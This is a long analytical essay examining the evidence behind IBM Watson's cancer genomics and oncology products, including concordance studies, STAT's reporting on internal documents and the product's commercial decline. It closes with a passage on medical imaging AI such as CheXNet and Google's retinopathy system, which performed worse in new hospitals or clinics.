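Yokoyama and colleagues describe another patient, a man of 55 with a lymphoma that kept returning to his brain and spinal cord. His tumour had 59 mutations. A doctor took three days to pick out the important ones, while Watson reached nearly the same answer in a few minutes, including ibrutinib, a drug that can reach the central nervous system. Watson performed about as well as in the famous case, but Japan had not approved ibrutinib for the man's type of lymphoma, so his doctor did not prescribe it and his treatment stayed the same.

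東京大学政策ビジョン研究センター's *血液腫瘍でAIの判断、8割が専門医と一致* (2019), a University of Tokyo report on a talk by the hospital's Koichiro Yuji, gives an agreement rate of 79% between Watson and specialists across 186 cases of blood cancer. Yuji said that in 2016, the year of the headlines, the tool had made scattered errors and missed mutations that specialists found, but that further training had made errors much rarer. This is a respectable record for an assistant whose work a specialist will check. Watson dismissed some mutations that the specialists thought important and listed some on weak evidence, but it also found a few that the specialists had probably overlooked. In several cases, the specialists added a drug to their list because Watson had suggested it.

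### North Carolina and *60 Minutes*

CBS broadcast its segment on 9 October 2016 to more than 12 million viewers, according to IBM's *Revolutionizing Cancer Care*. In it, Sharpless described an analysis of 1,000 patients whose cases had already been reviewed by UNC's molecular tumour board, a group of doctors and scientists who look for treatments that match a tumour's mutations. He said Watson found what the doctors had recommended in 99% of cases, and in 30% it also "found something new". CBS News' advance notice, *A.I. making a difference in cancer care*, said Watson had done "better than the doctors" in some respects.

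The study behind these figures appeared in a journal more than a year later. In *Enhancing Next-Generation Sequencing-Guided Cancer Care Through Cognitive Computing*, Patel, Michelini and colleagues gave Watson for Genomics the cancer type and full list of mutations for 1,018 past patients. The tool classified each mutation as harmful, probably harmful, of unknown significance, probably harmless or harmless. It then marked a gene as actionable if the mutation was harmful or probably harmful, published evidence suggested that a drug could target it, and such a drug was approved or under investigation. Finally, it matched each actionable gene to drugs and to trials that were recruiting patients. The process took about three minutes per case.

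The doctors on the board had confirmed actionable mutations in 703 of the 1,018 patients, and Watson marked all of those mutations as actionable too. This agreement was to be expected, because both started from the same list of mutations, produced by UNC's own software, and Watson's list of actionable genes covered the board's. In The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care*, the pathologist Nirali Patel explained that the board worked from about 150 genes it considered actionable, and that all of them were on Watson's list. Watson's list was longer, so its value depends on the quality of what it added to the board's findings.

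Watson in effect proposed adding eight genes to a list, and a UNC committee accepted seven as meeting the centre's own definition of actionable. Mutations in those seven turned up in 323 patients, or 32%, and more than half of these patients (176) had mutations in one gene, ARID1A. Seven out of eight is a good score, but it is evidence from eight judgements, and the large number of patients mostly reflects how common the mutations are. Viewers who heard "300-plus people" could easily imagine that Watson had noticed something different in each of 300 tumours.

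Timing also favoured Watson. The board had reviewed the cases between November 2011 and May 2015, while Patel and colleagues ran all of them through Watson in November 2015. Watson could therefore draw on six months to four years of research that did not exist when the doctors met. For nearly a quarter of the 323 patients, the new finding rested on a trial that had opened within the month before Watson's run. In Cancer Network's *Cognitive Computing Gives Precision Cancer Care a Boost*, William Kim, one of the researchers, described a trial that had opened only a week or two before. Sharpless said on television that his team would have considered the findings actionable "had we known about it at the time of the diagnosis", but the doctors could not have known about trials that had not yet opened. A fairer test would have had the board review the same patients again in November 2015, or would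 have restricted Watson to what was available on the date of each original review.

Patel and colleagues partly answered this. The eight genes were still missing from the board's list in November 2015, so a fresh review using that list would have missed them too. They also argued that a hospital could not just run Watson once, copy the new genes and carry on without it, because new papers and trials change the list almost daily and people are poorly suited to keeping up. Both points are reasonable and make a decent case for some kind of automatic updating, but they do not show how Watson would compare with a hospital that paid someone to update its list every month.

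Very few of the findings could still help anyone:

| Patients in the North Carolina study | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases that Watson re-analysed | 1,018 |
| Patients with new findings that the committee accepted | 323 |
| Of these, no sign of cancer at follow-up | 145 |
| Died | 98 |
| Lost to follow-up or withdrew | 33 |
| Active disease, so the finding might change treatment | 47 |
| Known to have entered a trial because of a Watson finding | 0 |

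The researchers reported the results to the doctors of the 47 patients with active disease, who made up less than 5% of the whole group. They attributed this small number mainly to the age of the cases, which is fair, because a tool that ran when each patient first came to the board would have had more chance to help. They knew of none of the 47 who had then joined a clinical trial, and the paper describes no other change in treatment. They also acknowledged that finding a mutation with a matching drug does not mean the drug will work. Most of the new findings qualified patients for trials that were still testing whether the drugs worked.

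CBS News chose to show Pam Sharpe, a patient whose bladder cancer had spread and who had already tried several treatments. Watson flagged a mutation that her doctors had initially overlooked, which gave them another option to consider. "It may have extended my life," she said. CBS News reported in the same segment that she died of an infection a few months after the interview, before she could receive any treatment based on the finding.

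UNC adopted the tool before the paper was published. CBS filmed in March 2016, according to UNC Lineberger, the university's cancer centre. By the time of the broadcast, Sharpless had used Watson on more than 2,000 patients and had begun making it part of standard care. The researchers submitted their paper in April 2017, and the journal published it online that November. Twelve of the paper's 25 authors worked for IBM. Latus later reported that the tumour board had "essentially" retired, and quoted Sharpless as saying that "Patel plus Watson is better than 20 committed physicians drinking coffee". The study had compared the board with Watson alone, not with Patel and Watson working together, so it did not test his claim.

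### Two further tests

Researchers at Japan's National Cancer Center Hospital in Tokyo, a different institution from the one in the leukaemia story, measured the tool's errors as well as its discoveries. Itahashi, Kondo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Clinical Genome Sequence Analysis by Watson for Genomics*, took 785 mutations from 198 patients with solid tumours and compared Watson's classifications with those of the hospital's experts. The two agreed on 705, a concordance of 89.8%. (Concordance is the share of cases in which a system and a group of experts give the same answer.)

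That figure looks less impressive given that a program that called every mutation harmless would have agreed with the experts 67% of the time. Watson identified 206 (80%) of the 257 mutations that the experts considered harmful, and flagged only 29 of the 528 that they did not.

Investigators from the hospital and IBM then reviewed the 80 disagreements together and concluded that Watson was probably wrong in 46, split almost evenly between false alarms and misses. One of the misses was a well-known lung cancer mutation for which drugs exist. The experts reversed their decision in two cases. The remaining 32 disagreements resulted from different thresholds or unsettled science, so they were not necessarily errors.

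About a year later, the team tested a newer version of the tool, which agreed with the experts on 94.5% of the same mutations. Itahashi and colleagues say that IBM's updates were unrelated to their study, but IBM staff had by then discussed the disagreements in detail, so new patients would have made a cleaner test. Watson also proposed 88 of the 104 targeted treatments that the experts had suggested, and another 225 that they had not. The study did not follow patients to see whether any of these treatments worked, so the extra 225 could be valuable options or suggestions that doctors would have to spend time rejecting.

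The New York study *Sequencing and curation strategies for identifying candidate glioblastoma treatments* (Frank, Koyama and colleagues, 2019) tested a research version of the Watson tool on 30 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. On average, Watson found 71% of the mutations the experts had picked out as relevant, and about 80% of its own picks matched theirs. When both had identified the same mutation, Watson found 74% of the experts' drug targets. IBM and the researchers regularly discussed the discrepancies, adjusted the tool and reran it on all the patients up to that point, so these figures may somewhat overstate its performance.

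A search of published papers could miss unpublished results that doctors knew about. For one patient, Watson chose a target that matched the drug palbociclib, while the experts chose a different gene. At their meetings, the experts had heard preliminary, unpublished results from a glioblastoma trial of palbociclib that later stopped early, and these results had made them less inclined to recommend the drug.

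By the end of the study, Watson matched mutations to drugs within six minutes, whereas the experts took an average of 1.9 months. That average probably includes a lot of waiting, because it runs until the meeting at which the experts presented each case. But the delay still made the results less useful, since at least eight of the 30 patients died or declined seriously before their doctors received them. This supports Tojo's view that speed was the main benefit, although speeding up one step could only help so much when the whole process took an average of 4.5 months from the arrival of the sample.

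Frank and colleagues report that doctors used the information to change treatment in 10% of cases. That information came from the sequencing and the experts' review, so it can't be credited to Watson. Of the three patients whose treatment they describe, one was stable 18 months after diagnosis and two had died.

### One name for several products

The work in Tokyo, North Carolina and New York all concerned the analysis of mutations. IBM mainly sold hospitals a different product, Watson for Oncology, which read a patient's medical record and ranked possible treatments. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, had trained it on their own approach. Because the two products differed in their inputs, training and outputs, a good result for one was weak evidence about the other, just as a win on *Jeopardy!* was weak evidence about either.

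Someone following the news would have had trouble telling the two products apart. *60 Minutes* called the system just "Watson" and, partway through Sharpe's story, cut to an IBM executive explaining how Watson had learned to read medical scans. The Conversation's *AI can excel at medical diagnosis* described the Tokyo case and then the training at Memorial Sloan Kettering, which it called similar work. Feldman paired the Tokyo patient with a breast cancer consultation in India. The article in The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer specialists, named Watson for Oncology in its headline, above a photograph of Patel and Sharpless using Watson for Genomics. It reported the North Carolina results further down. Its text named the two products correctly, so a careful reader could have told them apart.

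IBM did not make the distinction consistently. Its blog post on the night of the broadcast named Watson for Genomics. When CBS repeated the segment in June 2017, however, IBM (2017) wrote that Watson had identified "300 additional therapies" that a team of physicians could not. The study had found seven additional genes in 323 patients. The 2017 post then immediately discussed Watson for Oncology and its expansion to at least 12 types of cancer. Kenny had already exaggerated what was probably the same result at the December conference. He said that Watson proposed "an additional diagnosis" about a third of the time, but the study's additional findings were mutations that might qualify someone for a drug trial, not diagnoses.

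In 2017, there was still no evidence that patients did better with Watson for Oncology. Mark Kris, who led the work at Memorial Sloan Kettering, told The ASCO Post that year, "I can't give you a clinical trial result yet." Hospitals in Thailand, India, South Korea and Slovakia were already using the system to help treat patients.

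## Watson for Oncology in hospitals: sales before trials

IBM had been selling Watson for Oncology for about three years when STAT reporters Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz published an investigation of it in September 2017. They had interviewed dozens of doctors and IBM executives and watched hospital staff use the system. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which reprints their article, reports that nobody had completed a study of how the product affected doctors or patients. The research consisted of short conference reports, and all but one came from a paying customer or included IBM staff as authors.

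### How the product worked

A hospital gave Watson a patient's details, such as age, the type and stage of the cancer, test results and earlier treatments. If the hospital had not linked Watson to its electronic records, someone had to type these in. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering data and then clicked a button marked "Ask Watson". The system showed possible treatments in three colors: green for its first choice, orange for alternatives the doctor could consider, and red for treatments it did not recommend. It also supplied journal articles and figures on survival and side effects.

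The rankings came from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. They worked through cases with IBM's engineers, decided which treatments belonged in which group, and corrected Watson's answers until it reproduced their choices. McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, who tested the product in a study described below, put the initial training for breast cancer at more than 550 cases. In July 2017, the training totals for eight types of cancer ranged from 106 cases for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, according to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). One or two doctors did the training for each type of cancer.

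Most of these cases described invented patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that it had started with real records, but that treatment was changing so fast that old cases often showed outdated care. This is a sensible reason, but invented patients have no outcomes for Watson to learn from. Even when the trainers used real cases, they taught Watson which treatment the hospital's doctors preferred and left out whether the patient had lived or died. A green label therefore reflected the preference of Memorial Sloan Kettering's specialists rather than a finding by Watson that similar patients lived longer on the treatment.

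That difference matters little for many patients, because good specialists follow trial results, but it matters more where there are few trials. Ross and Swetlitz watched three oncologists teach Watson about bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One of them, Marisa Kollmeier, called this "the hard part of this whole game", because they had to assign colours with little evidence. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended the hospital's influence as "a very unapologetic bias". He wanted doctors who seldom see a rare cancer to benefit from the experience of colleagues who see it often.

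Seidman's aim was reasonable, but some customers misunderstood what they were buying. A surgeon at Jupiter told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". The head of a New Jersey hospital group believed Watson held data on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and which treatments had worked best.

The journal articles could add to the confusion, because Watson looked them up separately and they did not determine its ranking. Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in South Korea, sometimes asked Watson about a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. For reasons Kang could not find out, Watson would recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy he normally used only when cancer had spread to the nodes, and cite a study of patients whose cancer had spread there.

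### Adoption and price

By September 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use the product, but only two were in the United States. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought, and sometimes consulting fees. In July 2018, IBM said that 230 hospitals had used its cancer products, including Watson for Genomics, to support the care of more than 84,000 patients (quoted in Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). This figure does not show how many of those patients the software helped.

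The product's value probably depended heavily on who was using it. In one meeting at Jupiter, Watson recommended a chemotherapy that the oncologists had already chosen for a 73-year-old man with lung cancer. One of them said that the articles had made him more confident, but that he had learned nothing new. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand, staff added local treatments to the system, and the doctors then saw little point in having it repeat their own advice.

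Bumrungrad's Watson manager, Nan Chen, was much more enthusiastic about a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists. The general doctors there followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Watson may have done the most good there, since a Memorial Sloan Kettering specialist's preference is likely to be better than a generalist's guess. But its mistakes were also most likely to reach patients there, because nobody at the hospital had the training to recognise them.

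### The MD Anderson project

The most expensive failure under the Watson name was a different product, the Oncology Expert Advisor, which the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working on with IBM in 2012. It was meant to read the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients, advise on their care and match them to clinical trials. The centre spent $62.1 million on it over four years and never used it to treat patients, as McCallion (2017) reports in *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project*. IBM stopped supporting the project in September 2016.

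University auditors criticised how the centre had awarded contracts and paid invoices. They also found that nobody had connected the tool to the centre's new records system, so its data were out of date. But they explicitly offered no opinion on the science or on how well the tool worked. Lynda Chin, who had led the project until 2015, told Xconomy that it was "a success technically" (*UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*). IBM agreed and said the tool's advice had matched that of experts 90% of the time, the trade magazine MM&M reported.

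MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions* blamed both partners for inflating expectations. Chin's account to STAT suggests how this happened. Her team spent many hours teaching the machine to handle the abbreviations, shorthand and errors in medical notes. She also came to think that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which kinds of patient respond to which drugs. Her experience is good evidence that the task was harder than IBM's advertising implied. The cancelled contract is much weaker evidence about the quality of the advice, and no evidence about Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed separately.

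### The parachute argument

IBM did not have to run a clinical trial before selling Watson for Oncology in the United States or South Korea, according to Yoon Sup Choi, a Korean investor who has written a book on medical AI. Andrew Norden, an oncologist who was IBM Watson Health's deputy health chief until August 2017, told STAT that a trial was unnecessary. "Has there ever been a randomized trial of parachutes for paratroopers?" he asked. He said many accepted medical practices also lack randomised trials, and that giving doctors the best information was "a no-brainer".

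Norden was right that medicine does not need a trial of everything. People trust parachutes without a trial because nearly everyone who falls from an aeroplane without a parachute dies within minutes, from an obvious cause, while nearly everyone with a working parachute lives. An effect that large is visible after a handful of jumps.

A better choice of chemotherapy has a much smaller effect, which takes years to appear. Suppose 75% of patients survive for five years on one treatment and 70% on another. If a doctor gives each treatment to 100 patients, the worse one will have at least as many survivors as the better one about one time in four. A trial would need about 1,250 patients on each treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A doctor can therefore practise for decades without noticing which treatment is better, and could not tell from experience whether Watson's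 advice was helping.

The software's effect would be smaller still, because it can only help patients whose treatment it changes. If Watson improved the choice for one patient in ten, and each improvement raised the chance of survival by five percentage points, survival across the hospital would rise by half a point. Detecting that would take about 130,000 patients in each group. This is a better argument for Norden than the parachute comparison, since no company could reasonably run such a trial before selling its first copy. But a smaller trial could have measured how often doctors changed their treatment choices, whether the new choices followed national guidelines, and how costs and side effects changed.

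Inside IBM, Norden sounded much less confident. In a presentation to colleagues on 26 June 2017, which STAT later obtained, he wrote that sophisticated customers would want evidence that Watson saved money, improved the quality of care and kept doctors to the guidelines. He added that the product as designed was "unlikely to impact any of the above". He warned that a rigorous study at that point would be "a very high-risk endeavor" that could embarrass IBM and seriously harm its business.

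### What concordance measures

Most of the published research measured how often Watson agreed with a hospital's own doctors, often a team of surgeons, oncologists and other specialists. High agreement is useful if it saves specialists' time. S. P. Somashekhar of Manipal Hospitals in India told STAT that his hospital's team of 20 doctors typically studied its cases for a week and then spent an hour discussing them. For every case it discussed, it had no time for five others. If Watson usually gives the answer the team would have given, patients in those five cases might get something close to the team's advice within seconds.

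A concordance study treats the doctors' choice as the correct answer, so it cannot show whether Watson's recommendations are better. It counts a disagreement as a failure even when Watson recommends a better treatment, and an agreement as a success even when Watson and the doctors are both wrong. A perfect score would mean that Watson's advice would not have changed any of those doctors' treatment choices, although it might still help doctors elsewhere.

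The score also depends on what researchers count as agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined seven studies from China, India and South Korea that reported how Watson labelled the treatment each team chose.

| Watson's label for the treatment that the doctors chose | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended (green) | 959 | 55% |
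| For consideration (orange) | 503 | 29% |
| Not recommended (red) | 166 | 10% |
| No such option in Watson | 110 | 6% |
| Total | 1,738 | 100% |

The doctors chose a treatment that Watson rated as preferred in 55% of cases. Counting orange treatments, which Watson rated as acceptable but not preferred, raises the concordance rate to 84%. (The paper's abstract gives 81.5% for a slightly different set of studies, but its own subtotals for that set add up to about 84%.) Someone who wants Watson to replace the team needs the 55% figure, because a program that coloured every treatment orange would score 100% on the broader definition without giving any advice.

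The 55% agreement rate is hard to judge without knowing how often two hospitals' teams would agree with each other. Cancer specialists often differ, especially after a first treatment has failed. The average is also less international than it looks, because 1,000 of the 1,738 cases came from two Indian studies led by Somashekhar. In the larger one, with 638 breast cancer patients, agreement was 93% under the broader definition.

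Some studies raised their scores by leaving out patients for whom Watson had no advice. A Chinese study of lung cancer dropped 33 of its 182 patients because Watson did not cover their cases, and reported 66% agreement among the remaining 149. If those 33 patients count as failures, the rate is 54%. Leaving them out is fair for judging the quality of Watson's advice, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the product has to treat those patients too.

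### Why agreement varied so much

Oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tested Watson for Oncology on their own patients, agreed with it in only about 33% of cases, and decided not to buy it. Their director, Leif Jensen, said that Watson relied too heavily on American studies. The hospital never published the test, but it was a cheap and effective way to decide. Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018) later advised hospitals to ask AI companies for this kind of demonstration on the hospital's own data before fully committing.

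Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 published studies of Watson for Oncology and reported that its agreement with doctors ranged from 23% to 96%. Their table also contains a lower figure, 12%, for 42 Chinese patients with stomach cancer. The 96% comes from the same study, in which Watson agreed with the doctors on 23 of 24 ovarian cancers but only 5 of the 42 stomach cancers.

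Differences in local drug use explain much of the disagreement. Chinese hospitals often treat stomach cancer with SOX, a drug combination that follows Japanese practice and that Watson did not offer. In a study of 235 patients in Qingdao, agreement was 54.5%, and it would have been 77.9% if Watson had listed SOX as an acceptable choice. In the Chinese lung cancer study, adding two locally used drugs would have raised agreement from 66% to 93%.

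Cost had a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues note that many Chinese patients could not afford trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug that Watson recommended, and had to start with chemotherapy instead. In one South Korean study, Watson's recommendations matched the doctors' choices for 64% of patients with advanced colorectal cancer until the national insurer began paying for newer biologic drugs. The doctors switched to these drugs while Watson kept recommending the older chemotherapy, and agreement fell to 20%. Mark Kris, the lead trainer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, admitted to STAT that updating Watson was "a struggle". One research presentation had recently changed the guidelines for advanced lung cancer within a week, faster than Watson's trainers could respond.

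Agreement was generally lower for older patients, who may be too frail for the strongest treatments. It was also usually lower for advanced cancers, where there is less evidence to guide treatment. Lung cancer was an exception, with more agreement at the advanced stage.

A concordance rate counts all these disagreements equally, although their consequences differ greatly. If a Chinese doctor prescribes SOX and Watson suggests an equally good American combination, the patient is no worse off either way. But one patient in the lung cancer study also had active tuberculosis. Watson recommended standard chemotherapy and radiotherapy, which Zhou and colleagues explain might have spread the infection and quickly killed the patient. The doctors treated the tuberculosis first.

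### Doctors' decisions and patients' survival

*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) tested whether Watson changed doctors' treatment choices. Thirteen oncologists chose treatments using the records of 88 women with breast cancer at a New Jersey cancer centre. Three of the oncologists specialised in breast cancer, and the other ten mainly treated other cancers. Each doctor chose first without help, then again after seeing Watson's options and data on how other American hospitals had treated similar patients.

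The breast cancer specialists changed only 6% of their choices after seeing Watson, while the other oncologists changed about 39%. The other oncologists chose a green or orange treatment in 75.5% of their answers before seeing Watson and 95.3% afterwards. This is the best evidence that the product could influence decisions, and it supports Seidman's view that doctors working outside their own field stood to gain the most.

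It is less clear whether the new decisions were better. McNamara and colleagues scored the answers by Watson's own colour ratings, so a doctor who copied Watson would get full marks even when Watson was wrong. The breast cancer specialists chose a green or orange treatment in about 89% of their answers, with or without Watson's help. With its help, the other oncologists agreed with Watson more often than the specialists did, which suggests they deferred to it in some cases where a specialist would not. A better test would have measured whether their answers moved closer to the specialists'. Several of the authors worked for IBM or for Cota, the company that supplied the data on other hospitals. One of these authors was Norden, who had by then moved to Cota.

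In *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (2020), Tian, Liu and colleagues examined the survival of 235 patients whom a hospital in Qingdao had already treated for stomach cancer. Two senior doctors, who did not know which treatments the patients had received, entered their details into Watson. Patients whose actual treatment matched one that Watson rated green or orange lived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. After adjustment for the stage of the cancer and two other features of the tumour, the risk of death at any given time was about 63% lower in the matched group.

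Watson could not have caused this large difference, because it was not used in these patients' care. The two groups had received different treatments, and they may have differed in other ways too. Some patients may have missed a standard treatment because they were too ill or could not pay, and either problem could also shorten their lives.

The treatments are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Of the 107 patients whose treatment did not match, 55 received SOX, which earlier research cited by Tian and colleagues found about as effective as the combination Watson offered. If those 55 had lived as long as the patients whose treatment matched, the other 52 would have had to survive for only about two months on average to produce the gap. Among patients with the most advanced cancers, survival did not differ reliably between the groups.

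Wu and colleagues list two studies of colorectal cancer with a similar pattern, and warn that the stage of the disease could partly explain it. Together, the three studies give a reason to run a trial, but they cannot show that buying Watson would have helped a hospital keep more of its patients alive.

### The internal documents

In July 2018 STAT published extracts from two presentations that Norden had given to IBM managers in June and July 2017. Norden cited "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and blamed them mainly on Watson's training, which had used too few cases and sometimes departed from national guidelines. Norden also acknowledged that IBM had set up its concordance studies so that an unfavourable result was unlikely.

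In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its most prominent warning is against giving it to such patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the recommendation had come up during IBM's testing and that the man was not a real patient. In its statement to STAT, IBM did not dispute the examples. It said it had released 11 updates in the past year, added national guidelines for several cancers, and learned from customers' feedback.

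The documents contain no report that Watson's advice had harmed a patient. Nobody had followed the patients to find out, but some later accounts made stronger claims. Morris wrote that "no patients were harmed", and Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, wrote that no patients had died. An oncologist would probably have noticed the bevacizumab mistake, but if Watson had persuaded a doctor to use a slightly worse chemotherapy, the harm would have been as hard to see as the benefit of a slightly better one.

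The extracts show that the product sometimes gave dangerous advice, but not how often, because they do not give the number of recommendations from which the examples came. The review by Wu and colleagues includes some limited evidence from a study of 1,977 Chinese patients with breast cancer. The doctors' treatment differed from Watson's advice in 44% of cases. In a third of those, or about one patient in seven overall, the doctors' reason was that Watson had departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a widely used American source. Departing from a guideline is not necessarily unsafe, but Watson's users had reason to expect it to follow American guidelines unless its trainers had a good reason not to.

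IBM's public statements were much more favourable. In June 2017, the month of Norden's first presentation, the head of Watson Health, Deborah DiSanzo, told STAT that doctors would "revolt" if she took the product away. A doctor at Jupiter, quoted in the presentations, said that the hospital had bought it "for marketing" and could not use it for most cases. Both accounts may reflect real opinions, since hospitals in Mongolia and Florida needed very different things from the product. In spring 2018 another senior executive, John Kelly, said that Watson had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's data on past patients and their outcomes. By then IBM's managers had known for more than half a year that the training cases were mostly invented.

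### The end of the business

In June 2018, before STAT published the documents, IBM laid off some of Watson Health's staff and scaled back another part of the division, which helped hospitals manage their payment contracts. Ross and Swetlitz write in *Uncovering the safety flaws in IBM's Watson supercomputer* that, on the morning their story appeared, an executive told staff at an internal meeting that Watson for Oncology had missed its revenue targets. The executive also discussed plans to add data from real patients and to reflect how treatment differs between countries. DiSanzo left her post that October, according to KFF Health News' *Head Of IBM Watson Health To Depart Following Three Years At Helm*.

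Weak sales are not good evidence that the advice was bad. American clinics had bought computer-aided mammography in large numbers, largely because Medicare paid them to use it, even though it did little for their patients. Watson for Oncology had no comparable subsidy, was expensive to connect to hospital records, and often gave specialists information they already had. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* (Lohr, 2021) reported that by July 2021 IBM had settled for a less ambitious plan for the technology. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

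## Medical AI that scored well once and worse in new hospitals, 2016 to 2021

While IBM was selling Watson for Oncology without trials, other researchers were publishing medical AI systems whose performance they had measured on hundreds or thousands of cases and compared with that of doctors. Several of these systems still did much worse in a different hospital.

Suppose a developer tests a program on 10,000 scans from one hospital and it does well. The test gives a very precise success rate for that hospital, but a buyer elsewhere wants to know in what share of hospitals the program would work, and the developer has tried only one. Even if the developer picked that hospital at random, the 95% interval for the share would run from 2.5% to 100%, the same as after one success with one patient. A buyer can reasonably be more hopeful than that because hospitals have a lot in common. But developers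 rarely pick at random. They often test on scans from the hospital that supplied the training data, where the program is most likely to do well.

### Chest X-rays and hospital markers

By 2017, some AI researchers were already predicting the end of radiology as a job. That year, *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) described a program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". The program had learned from a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software had labelled these images by searching the radiologists' written reports. For the test, the team held back 420 images from the same collection and asked four Stanford radiologists to label them.

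Nobody had independent proof of which patients had pneumonia, so the team scored each reader by agreement with the others. Their measure, F1, is twice the number of images that both readers flag, divided by the total number of flags from the two readers. If two readers each flag 100 images and 40 of those are the same, F1 is 0.40. CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.084, so CheXNet was probably better than the average radiologist on these images, perhaps only slightly. One of the four radiologists scored higher than CheXNet, at 0.442. All the scores were low because readers often disagree about pneumonia on an X-ray. The radiologists worked without the patient's history or a side view of the chest, which they might have had in practice.

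Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt the model and tested it on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They used the area under the curve (AUC), as Fenton's team had for mammograms, to measure how well the model ranked patients, with 0.5 equal to random guessing.

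| Source of the training images | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC at other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The model did reliably worse at other hospitals in three of the five comparisons. The other two drops, both in Indiana, could be due to chance, since only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

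The model's score of 0.931 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH patients is suspiciously high, because it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The combined score could be higher than both because 34% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using any information about their lungs, would have scored 0.861.

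Zech and colleagues found that a neural network could tell with more than 99.9% accuracy which of these two hospitals an X-ray came from. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image.

They then tested whether the model was exploiting the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals. Each training set had 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and 5% of the patients overall had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When almost all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, its score rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Testing at the original hospitals therefore showed a large improvement even though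 the model had become worse at recognising pneumonia elsewhere.

Training a separate model for each hospital would not necessarily solve this. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, so a model could use the scanner as a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the difference between the scanners only when they looked through the images themselves.

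External validation can miss some shortcuts too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a program may learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Because hospitals everywhere use such tubes, the program could score well in all of them and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

### Google's eye-disease system in Thai clinics

Google's system for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, was backed by better evidence. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues trained it on 128,175 photographs from the United States and India, which 54 eye doctors had graded. They tested it on 9,963 new photographs from American screening sites and 1,748 from three French hospitals. The AUC was 0.991 on the American set and 0.990 on the French one. At the setting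 meant for screening, the system detected 97.5% of the cases that needed a referral in the American set and 96.1% in the French one, with specificities of 93.4% and 93.9%.

France had supplied none of the training data, so this was an external validation, and the system passed it. But these figures cover only photographs that the eye doctors considered clear enough to grade, which were 99.8% of the French set and 88% of the American one. Among the development photographs that doctors had checked for quality, 75% were clear enough. Gulshan and colleagues said further research should find out whether the system was practical in clinics and improved care.

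Thailand was a good place to test Google's system. The country had about 4.5 million patients for 200 retinal specialists, according to Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*, an extract from a magazine report. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and a result could take ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give one in ten minutes.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. Conditions in the clinics affected the system's performance and the nurses' work. Some photographs were too poor for the system to grade, and slow internet delayed the results.

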